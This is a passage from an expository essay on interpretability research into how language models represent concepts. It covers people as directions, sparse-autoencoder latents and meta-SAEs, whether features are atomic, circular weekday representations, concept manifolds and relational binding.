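| Pythia-2.8B, an open language model | 74% | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 84 |

The comparison favours the article vectors in one way, because each already belongs to an identified person, while a language model has to identify the person from the name.

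Half of the predictions from Llama's vectors were off by more than 84 years, an error that would put Einstein's death in 1871 or 2039 instead of 1955. The probe still explains 82% of the variance because the people span nearly 2,800 years, so getting the century roughly right is enough. Within a century, no set of vectors put people in close to the right order. A probe can do this well without Einstein's death year being stored in his vector, as long as the vector associates him with relativity, Princeton and the atomic bomb, which are enough to predict the period.

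Despite this result, Llama-2 may well produce the year 1955 when asked. But the result means that a probe can succeed whether the vector stores the date itself or only associations that reveal it. Barenholtz leaves causal tests out of his comparison, so it also doesn't show that the model uses either one to answer a question. The linear maps that Ravfogel and colleagues fitted to pretrained models have the same weakness because they are also correlational. For "native language" or "continent", associations might be nearly all that a probe needs.

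### Which view fits which layer

At the input, the vector at the last token of a name identifies at most a word, but probes there still do better than chance. For facts about people, Ravfogel and colleagues report a score of 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always comes first. Much of this may be because a surname often indicates a person's nationality or language.

The pointer view fits best in the early layers, up to about a quarter of the way through the network. There, attention combines the parts of the name, and the vector comes to single out one person. In experiments by Hochman and colleagues, the rest of the model could often get the answer from the vector by this stage. But the later layers could have done this either by selecting a fact already in the vector or by looking one up in their own weights.

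The best evidence for the description view comes from the middle layers and slightly later ones. The score for facts about people rose to 0.69 at the best layer, and across models and categories the best layer was usually 50–80% of the way through the model. So the model can use the vector to recall facts well before those facts are easiest to read from the vector itself. Some of this gap may arise because the probes test for facts in the form the model uses for output, while early layers may hold the same facts in another form. The rest would mean that the vector at first only identifies the person and gradually gains facts about them, and that later layers can sometimes retrieve a fact from the identity alone.

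The vector holds only some of the facts about a person. It probably includes common attributes of well-known people, but the model has to look up or work out facts that take several steps, such as the birthplace of a colleague's teacher.

A direction for a person, such as Einstein, seems to identify the person more than it supplies facts about them. Other directions active beside it seem to carry those facts. In the earlier test on Kobe Bryant, removing his own latents affected the answer, but so did removing the latents for California and the Lakers. If Bryant's direction had supplied the facts directly to the output, the other latents should have mattered much less.

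## Is a person's direction one feature or a bundle of features?

Other directions seem to encode most of the facts about Einstein, but his own direction could still overlap with them. It could combine a physicist direction, a German direction, and a component specific to him. An SAE would have one dictionary entry for him either way, so that entry doesn't show whether his direction is one feature or a bundle.

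### A worked example

Suppose a model has a direction p for physicists, g for Germans and u for famous people, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The Einstein direction is

e = 0.5p + 0.4g + 0.3u + r

where r is a remainder at right angles to the other three. The squares of the first three amounts are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.5. For e to have length 1, the squared length of r must also be 0.5. So half of the direction's squared length comes from attributes that Einstein shares with other people, and half is his own.

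Later layers can read each attribute with an inner product. If the activation vector is 8e, its inner products with p, g and u are 4, 3.2 and 2.4. These values don't identify Einstein, because a text about another famous German physicist could produce all three. The inner product with the remainder's direction does identify him, because it is 5.7 for Einstein and 0 for an unnamed physicist.

The shared parts also bring the directions for related people closer together. If the direction for Niels Bohr contains 0.5p and 0.3u, along with a Danish part and a remainder specific to him, its cosine with Einstein's direction is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Two random directions at GPT-3's width typically have a cosine of 0.009.

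We could describe 8e as one feature with a strength of 8, or as four features with strengths of 4, 3.2, 2.4 and 5.7. Both descriptions give the same vector, so we can't tell from the vector which is right. SAE training favours the first because the sparsity penalty adds up the activations, which come to 8 for a single Einstein latent and 15.3 for four separate latents. The activations of the three general latents alone would add up to 9.6, and those latents would still leave out half of the vector's squared length.

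*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one at a time. The larger SAE is sparser, but it captures nothing new and no longer has a latent for blue. Its "blue square" latent is easy to interpret, which shows that an interpretable latent can still combine simpler features.

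### What larger dictionaries add

An atomic feature is one that we can't usefully break down into simpler features. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs can find canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them using a method they call stitching.

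In stitching, the researchers take a latent from a larger SAE and add its contribution to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had something similar, and the sum counts it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and they can use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

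Testing every combination would take too long, so they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, which shows that small dictionaries leave information out.

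Among the reconstruction latents, one latent in a small dictionary sometimes corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is known as feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger dictionaries that were close to *several* latents in a smaller one, as we would expect if "blue" and "square" had combined into "blue square".

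David Chanin and colleagues have studied a related problem called feature absorption. In the worked example, an Einstein latent with an activation of 8 already adds 4 units of the physicist direction. A separate physicist latent has nothing left to add, so the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by turning that latent off. The physicist latent then activates on physicists in general but not on those with their own latents. Anyone who used it to search for texts about physicists would miss the ones about Einstein.

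SAE training starts from random values, set by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. Peng and colleagues used a stricter method that allowed each latent only one counterpart. On vectors from a Google model, they found counterparts for 91.8% of latents in dictionaries of 512 latents, but for only 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. Close to half of the latents in a large dictionary may therefore depend on the seed.

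### Breaking down the Einstein latent

Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions to find out whether latents have parts. They call the second SAE a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. The meta-SAE rewrites each original latent's direction as a sum of a few meta-latents.

The meta-SAE had only 2,304 meta-latents to represent a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, and it used about four for each latent. On average, about 85 latents therefore shared each meta-latent, so the meta-SAE couldn't simply copy the original dictionary.

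In an earlier post about the same project, Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, list the parts of a latent that is active on references to Einstein:

| Meta-latent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
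| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The list resembles the worked example but also includes a detail about spelling. It leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, which Bart and colleagues point out are rarer concepts than electricity and energy. The latent for rugby has parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

Splitting can follow the same pattern. In one dictionary, a general latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, it split into several latents. All of them had that meta-latent, and most had others as well. For example, the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence also had one for imperative verbs.

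The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By comparison, in a space with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector. Fitting the directions to the data would raise that figure somewhat, but probably to nowhere near 55%, so the latents must share a good deal of structure.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent's meta-latents made sense as its parts. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. For example, someone who knew only that a latent was related to science could choose Einstein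 over rugby, Android and two other options.

### From parts to the claim that latents aren't atomic

The argument against atomic latents has three premises:

1. An atomic feature can't be usefully broken down into simpler ones.
2. The decoder direction of a typical latent is approximately a sum of a few meta-latents.
3. Those meta-latents represent simpler concepts that are parts of the latent's concept.

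So a typical latent isn't atomic. Bart and colleagues give a reason to expect this of Einstein's latent. If a model represents "physicist" and "German" whenever it represents Einstein, the sparsest solution is to build those attributes into his latent.

The first premise is a definition, though "usefully" leaves some room for disagreement. The second is open to question because the meta-SAE doesn't explain 45% of the variance. The unexplained share may be larger for the Einstein latent. If its six meta-latents were at right angles to each other, their weights would account for only about 37% of its squared length, but related meta-latents probably overlap, which would change the figure. Bart and colleagues acknowledge that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents". They say the rest could be something unique to him, or could itself have parts.

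In the worked example, this leftover is r, the only part that distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists. If r has no parts, the model has a simple Einstein feature, and the SAE's latent mixes that feature with his attributes. The decomposition is therefore decent evidence that the latent is a compound, but not that the model lacks a simple Einstein feature.

The third premise is harder to defend, because two directions can be similar without one being part of the other. In the dictionary of 49,152 latents, the Einstein latent has a cosine of 0.47 with a latent for Thomas Edison. That is higher than any weight in the table above, but Edison is not a component of Einstein. The two latents are similar because the men share attributes. In a dictionary of 3,072 latents trained on the same activations, the Einstein latent has a cosine of 0.31 with a latent for mentions of Germany,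 but its cosine with a latent for WikiLeaks, Airbnb and other organisations is almost as high, at 0.29.

We can also build the general direction from the individual ones. Suppose 100 physicists each have a direction made up of 0.5p, where p is the "physicist" direction, and an unrelated remainder. When we average the 100 directions, the remainders largely cancel, and the average has a cosine of about 0.985 with p. We could therefore just as well say that "physicist" is made of Einstein, Bohr and 98 others. The only reason to prefer describing people in terms of "physicist" is that it's simpler, since a single direction then describes part of all 100 people, whereas the reverse takes many people to describe one direction.

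A meta-SAE finds general concepts because its dictionary is small. Bart and colleagues note that with as many entries as the original SAE, it would learn the same latents again. One commenter on their post objected that even an ideal dictionary might seem to have parts if a small, inaccurate meta-SAE could ignore the rare concepts with little added error. Another replied that the features in an ideal dictionary would share no structure, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. Both could be right about different dictionaries, because the second commenter assumes that ideal features are unrelated, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to test.

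Many decompositions also look less natural than Einstein's. The latent for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The latent for democratic principles and social equality has parts for personal development and for phrases related to emotions. The most common meta-latent has no clear meaning. Bart and colleagues describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked, so a typical decomposition is probably messier.

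Even a neat decomposition describes only what a latent adds to the activations. The latent's encoder determines when it is active. For example, a sentence about a prominent German astronomer matches four of Einstein's six meta-latents, but the Einstein latent should stay off.

If the parts are real, changing one should change the matching fact. Bart and colleagues tested this with the latents for Tokyo and Paris in GPT-2 Small. When they replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model placed Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. They then removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents and added one of Paris's, which represents words in Romance languages. After this change, the model favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

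This is suggestive, but the details are strange. Bart and colleagues removed three meta-latents, including the one for references to Japan, yet Tokyo stayed in Japan. Adding the Paris meta-latent for words containing "-us" moved it to France. They searched all the combinations of meta-latents for ones that worked, but could produce only four of the 15 possible sets of changes to country, language, continent and currency. With so many attempts, a few would probably have worked even if the labels were wrong.

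### Training against blended latents

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the same tool to change a dictionary during training. A small meta-SAE learns alongside the main SAE and tries to reconstruct its decoder directions. The main SAE then pays a penalty for each direction:

penalty = exp(−error²/σ²)

The error is the length of the difference between a direction and the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is close to 1 for directions that the meta-SAE reconstructs accurately and close to 0 for those it can't. Training therefore pushes the main SAE towards directions that are hard to build out of shared parts.

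On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the method reduced an average measure of how often latents occur together by 7.5%. The average interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 51.6% of latents scored better than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. With the strongest penalty, latents occurred together more often. Levinson suggests that a penalty this strong forces directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

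The clearest successes involve words with several meanings. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies" in both recipes and web browsers. Levinson's method produced one latent for baking and two for browser cookies. The SAEs for this model had not fully converged, however, so more training could have changed them.

The cookies and Einstein latents are bundles in different senses. The cookies latent is active on food *or* browsers, which have little in common, so splitting it makes each part easier to understand. Einstein is a physicist *and* a German *and* famous, and splitting his latent could leave the dictionary with no entry for him. Levinson accepts that Einstein may still be a good use of an entry. So a direction that we can build from others isn't necessarily a flaw in the dictionary.

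### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features may exist and that large SAEs can find them. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and add two conditions. At most K features are active on any text, and the directions are far enough apart that different sets of feature strengths, each with at most K active features, always produce different vectors. Dictionaries can then differ in their total number of features and in the largest number needed for any one text.

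The first theorem concerns uniqueness and assumes that the texts are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs in them with strengths that vary freely. Any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly must then be either the original with its entries reordered or less efficient. No different dictionary can describe the vectors with fewer features per text, and one with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many per text.

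The case of two features per text shows why. Texts about both physicists and Germans, with every mixture of strengths, fill out a plane in the activation space. A rival dictionary that also uses two directions per text can't cover this plane with a finite number of lines, so it must contain two directions that span the plane. The same holds for the plane filled out by texts about physicists and famous people. The two planes meet in a single line, the physicist direction, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction too. The result about smaller dictionaries takes a longer argument about how the entries of the two dictionaries match up. Peng and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so any problem is more likely to be in the assumptions than in the mathematics.

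Real SAEs are too small to contain every feature, and their reconstructions aren't exact. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle. If an SAE is close to the best possible for its size and allows the right number of active latents, it will find each atomic feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary.

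The number of features an SAE is guaranteed to find grows more slowly than its dictionary. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, for example, that number grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to find only about 5.7 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs found a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

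### Do people meet the conditions?

The blue-square example isn't rich, so it doesn't contradict the first theorem. No shape in it is both red and blue, and every blue square contains the same amounts of blue and square. If the amounts varied independently, a single "blue square" direction would no longer fit all the vectors, and the nine-latent dictionary would lose its advantage.

The same test applies to people. A text about Einstein's lectures might have a strong physicist component and a weak German one, while a text about his emigration might have the reverse. If the model represents these differences, no fixed mixture of the physicist and German directions will fit both texts, and an SAE needs a separate latent for each direction. If the attributes appear in the same proportions whenever Einstein does, one direction is enough, and richness fails. The published evidence doesn't show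 which case is closer to the truth.

The recovery principle needs a weaker condition. Among the cases where one feature is active, any other feature must be inactive in at least some fixed share. The Einstein feature might meet this condition if the physicist feature is inactive in passages about his violin, but not if the physicist feature is active every time the Einstein feature is.

Peng and colleagues' third theorem covers features that always occur with a broader feature, called their parent. It assumes that features form separate families, each with one parent and two children, and that exactly one child is active whenever its family is. They say that larger families are possible. But a passage about Einstein and Bohr would have two active children in the physicist family, and Einstein would also belong to the German family. So none of the three theorems clearly covers a famous person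 with several permanent attributes.

The third theorem also guarantees less about directions. It guarantees latents that are active on the right texts, but their directions may not be unique. Suppose the physicist feature is always active when Einstein is, and that a text has 5 units of p and 4 of e. Then

5p + 4e = 7p + 4(e − 0.5p)

Both sides use two directions and give the same vector, but e contains half a unit of p, while e − 0.5p contains none. A meta-SAE could find a physicist part in the Einstein direction if that direction is e, but not if it is e − 0.5p. So if an attribute always accompanies a person, there may be no fact about whether the person's direction contains it, even if the person and the attribute are both atomic features.

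### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. For each they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. If the recovery principle is right, many latents in a small dictionary should also appear in all the larger ones. The researchers counted two directions as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7, with these results:

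| Latents in the dictionary | Present in every larger dictionary, Google model | Present in every larger dictionary, Nvidia model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The middle row is the strongest evidence for stability, because each of those latents reappeared in all five larger dictionaries. For the Google model, the figure in the last row is close to the 54.5% of latents that reappear when training starts from another seed at the same size, so it is less weak than it looks. At the two smaller sizes, changing the seed made less difference than changing the size. In the larger dictionaries, more common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

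A second test compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the other SAE. For comparison, the test also included principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Its directions depended heavily on the texts, with at most 15% matching and a median of 1%.

The third test is the most relevant to splitting and absorption. If large SAEs find both parents and children, a general latent that disappears as a dictionary grows should eventually return. Peng and colleagues looked at latents for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the general "a" latent was active on words with three particular beginnings:

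| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, narrower latents activated on most of these words instead. The "ab" latent's direction was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the general "a" direction, much as the Einstein latent contains some of the physicist direction in the worked example. The researchers call such mixtures molecules. The largest dictionary had both the general and narrow latents, but the researchers used its latents as stand-ins for atoms, so those latents were pure by definition.

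The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per text as the largest ones, which suggests that the main cause was too much sparsity rather than too small a dictionary. Training strongly favors folding "physicist" into "Einstein" when an SAE can use only 32 latents per text, but a limit of 128 leaves room for separate latents.

All of this evidence comes from embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, while the person latents in Claude 3 Sonnet come from the residual stream. Peng and colleagues list residual streams among the representations still to test.

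### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the evidence on the two sides is compatible because it concerns different properties. Peng and colleagues mostly measured whether the same latents recur, while Leask and colleagues measured whether latents resemble sums of other latents. A latent can recur and still be a combination of others. For example, most collections of text that mention Einstein describe him as a famous physicist, so an SAE trained on any of them could learn the same mixture. Finding his latent in every dictionary would show that it reflects something regular in the model's vectors, but the latent could still have parts.

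The novel latents that Leask and colleagues found also fit the recovery principle, which predicts that larger dictionaries will add rarer features. Neither group claims that any existing SAE is complete.

The two groups disagree about what happens as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs increasingly learn compounds, so they break large-dictionary latents down into more general ones. Peng and colleagues expect compounds to break up in large enough dictionaries, so they describe small-dictionary latents as mixtures of large-dictionary ones. For example, one latent in their dictionary of 4,096 combines the word "transform", electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Each of these has its own latent in their dictionary of 131,072.

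A difference in sparsity may explain part of the disagreement. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents barely changed, from 42 at a size of 3,072 to 44 at 98,304. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. They suspect that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were also too sparse. That would explain why the Golden Gate Bridge latent lies close to those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, since each could contain the same San Francisco feature.

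Their data on word beginnings support this explanation. Among latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine between two directions was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 and 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072, where twice as many latents could be active. But word beginnings are far simpler than people. The largest dictionary for the Google model contains a chain from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane", so a person can have a latent alongside broader latents for his field. The researchers don't report whether the Coltrane direction still contains some of the jazz direction.

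One could test this directly by training several SAEs on the same residual stream, changing only the limit on how many latents can be active at once, and then training a meta-SAE on each. If the general parts of the Einstein latent shrink as the limit rises, the bundle was largely a product of the limit. If they stay the same size, that would be better evidence that the model itself represents Einstein partly through features it shares with other physicists and Germans.

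## Does a concept always lie along one line?

So far, we have treated the concept of Einstein as a line, whether its direction is simple or compound. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one fixed direction, and only the strength can vary from text to text. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't seem to fit on a line. A model may also represent the same person differently in different contexts, and a sum of directions leaves out who did what to whom.

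### The circle of weekdays

Suppose a model stored the days of the week along one direction, with a strength of 1 for Monday and 7 for Sunday. Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart of any two days, even though they are consecutive. Arranging the days evenly around a circle puts Sunday next to Monday. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is 51.4° further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Their first coordinates are the same, so the model needs both coordinates to distinguish them. Moving two days later is always a rotation of about 103°.

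*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A location might reduce to latitude and longitude. The weekday circle doesn't reduce, because knowing one coordinate of a day narrows down the other, and no rotation makes either coordinate zero for most of the days.

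To find such features, the researchers grouped SAE latents from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity, then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. Few of the other high-scoring groups were easy to interpret, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

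They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a circle to the activation vectors at the weekday's token and moved the point for one day to the position of another. They replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The point's two coordinates were therefore nearly enough for the later layers to identify the day.

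Defenders of linear directions can accept the circle with a small change to their hypothesis. The hypothesis makes two claims, that each feature has one dimension and that activation vectors are sums of a few features. The circle contradicts only the first. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a plane. In their revised version, each feature has its own small subspace and is described by a short list of numbers instead of a single strength. An ordinary feature has a list with one entry.

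### What the circle is for

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it also represents the months in a circle, where rotating August by six places would give the same answer. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, sometimes with an extra 100 (so 114 instead of 14). It never answered with a month. The circle was present at the word "August". At the last token, where the model combines the two inputs, the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18, but the circle didn't reliably appear until layers 22–25.

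The experiment by Engels and colleagues shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they rotate the circle. Representing the sums still takes more than single directions, because the sums lie on circles with periods such as 5 and 10, and each circle takes two dimensions.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between two days of the week means anything to Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a closed curve through the model's average vectors for the seven days and steered the model along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes, but they had steered close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

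The space between days does not seem to represent time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

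The gaps don't seem to represent doubt either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the day was certain.

This arrangement is much closer to the original hypothesis than a smooth ring would be. Each day has its own line out from the centre, and distance along that line acts like the strength of the concept. The main difference from the hypothesis is that the seven lines lie in one plane, so the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of about 0.62 instead of being nearly at right angles. Weekdays are discrete, though, and concepts that vary continuously could turn out differently.

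### How an SAE cuts up a curve

Some concepts, such as colour, temperature and age, vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors for such concepts and found smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a second dimension. The researchers model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds. A feature with a single direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray.

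An SAE rebuilds each point as a sum of fixed directions, with strengths that can't be negative. Four latents, pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, can rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1. But a point at 45° needs two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, and the sparsity penalty grows with the total strength, which is 1.41. With twelve latents spaced 30° apart, no point needs a total above 1.04. Training therefore favours using more latents, each active on one short stretch of the circle.

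Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. The alternative, which they call capture, is a small fixed group of latents that together span the whole manifold. In tests on artificial data, SAEs came closest to capture when about four latents could be active at a time. Unrelated groups of latents shared each manifold when the limit was lower, and many redundant latents were active at every point when it was higher. Their SAEs mostly learned a mixture of tiling and capture, which makes the manifold's shape hard to see from any single latent.

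Tiling could explain some known problems with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different points, so their dictionaries differ even if both describe the curve well. Steering with one latent moves the activation in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. Some latents that look like separate concepts may also be pieces of a larger surface. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is weakly active on nearby landmarks, roughly as we would expect if it were one piece of a surface of places.

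A single direction is more likely to suit a person than a colour, because there is a continuous range of shades between blue and green but no series of people between Einstein and Bohr for a curve to pass through. If a model represents people the way it represents weekdays, a person's direction may overlap with those of similar people, but the amount along it still measures how strongly that person is represented.

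Some researchers propose regions of activation space, rather than directions, as the basic unit. Gupta and colleagues found that small changes to activations near each weekday had little effect on later layers, while changes in between had a large effect. If later layers respond the same way throughout a region, the exact direction hardly matters. Engels and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal to divide the space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. In a network with ReLUs, the same neurons are on throughout each polytope, so the network computes one linear function inside it and a different one across the border. Regions and directions can be compatible, since a neuron that measures activation along the Einstein direction and applies a threshold divides the space into two regions, one where the next layer responds as if Einstein is present and one where it doesn't.

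GRUs, an older type of network, are a harder case for linear directions. Lee and colleagues describe how GRUs can store a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion. A vector's length then identifies the token's position rather than how strongly a feature is present, so the linear hypothesis doesn't fit even if a feature can occupy a larger subspace.

### One person in different contexts

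An article on relativity and an article on refugees may both mention Einstein, but different facts about him matter in each, so his entity vectors will differ. A single direction can still represent him in both, because context can add other directions to the vector. The single direction would fail only if context also changed the part of the vector that represents Einstein himself.

Gupta and colleagues measured how context affects the vectors for weekdays. They took tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. The vectors for any one day were widely scattered in the plane of the circle, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each. The spread fell to 0.23, and the vectors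 formed seven distinct clusters. Context had mostly shifted all seven days together, leaving the differences between them intact.

The same procedure would work for people, with names such as Einstein, Faraday and Curie swapped into the same sentences. The results might be less tidy, because most sentences that end in "Monday" would make equally good sense with "Tuesday", whereas a sentence about exile fits Einstein far better than Faraday. Context might therefore affect Einstein's vector differently from Faraday's.

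When concepts share a name, the model has to represent them with different directions. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. They argue that identifying the concept may take context, but that once identified, it should be recognisable as the same concept elsewhere. "Michael Jordan" could be the basketball player or a well-known machine learning researcher. If a sentence begins with "Michael Jordan" and only later mentions statistics, the vector at the name can't encode which man is meant, and the model has to resolve this at later tokens. A probe that finds the basketball player at the name may then be detecting the model's default interpretation.

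The layer also matters. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a direction can persist from one layer to the next, but it may not. Engels and colleagues used an SAE to find a plane for the weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and intervening in the same plane at layer 6 worked about as well. A plane from an ordinary probe at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6. Across more layers, the representation can change form. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, for reasons that are still unknown.

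Finding one direction for a concept doesn't rule out others. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, across several layers. A model could likewise represent a famous person in more than one way.

### Who praised whom

If a model represented a sentence only by adding the directions for its concepts, "Einstein praised Bohr" and "Bohr praised Einstein" would both be e + b + p, where e, b and p are the directions for Einstein, Bohr and praise. The sum doesn't show who praised whom. This is an example of the binding problem, the question of how a system keeps track of which things belong together. Language models usually handle such sentences correctly, so their activations must contain more than this sum.

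A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so the two names aren't added together at the start. But the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, so that vector has to draw on both names without mixing them up.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways in which networks might combine directions to represent relations. One of the older ideas is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky applied to the problem in 1990. It multiplies every coordinate of the role's vector by every coordinate of the vector for the person who fills it. If the praiser's role is (1, 0) and the role of the person praised is (0, 1), the result amounts to two slots side by side. The first sentence becomes (e, b) and the second becomes (b, e). The drawback is that each role needs a full-sized slot, so ten roles at GPT-3's width would take 122,880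 numbers.

A cheaper scheme keeps the width fixed and multiplies each person's direction by a matrix for the role. The two sentences become

Ae + Bb and Ab + Be

Einstein then has two directions, Ae when he praises someone and Be when someone praises him. An SAE would probably learn a latent for each, and neither would be active on every mention of him.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes graph neural networks, whose architecture includes a node for each object and an edge for each relation. A standard transformer isn't given such a graph and has to represent the relations in its activation vectors.

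*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) presents evidence of how two models do this. In the text "Einstein was born in Ulm and moved to Princeton. Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris," the people and relations can be numbered in order of appearance. Einstein is person 1 and Curie is person 2, while birth is relation 1 and moving is relation 2. "Paris" then belongs to the pair (2, 2).

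The researchers generated many longer texts of this kind and took the activation vectors at words like "Paris" from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A linear map with only a few components could recover both numbers almost perfectly from these vectors. When the researchers plotted the vectors in the two main dimensions, the points formed a grid with one cell for each pair of numbers.

They then tested whether the model uses the grid:

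- They moved the vector for one answer across the plane. The model favoured that answer most when the vector was inside the correct cell.
- They changed the relation number in the question by one. The model's preference shifted towards the answer in the neighbouring cell, and changing the person number gave a similar result.
- They disturbed the vectors within the grid's subspace, and accuracy fell sharply. Disturbing them in a random subspace had little or no effect.

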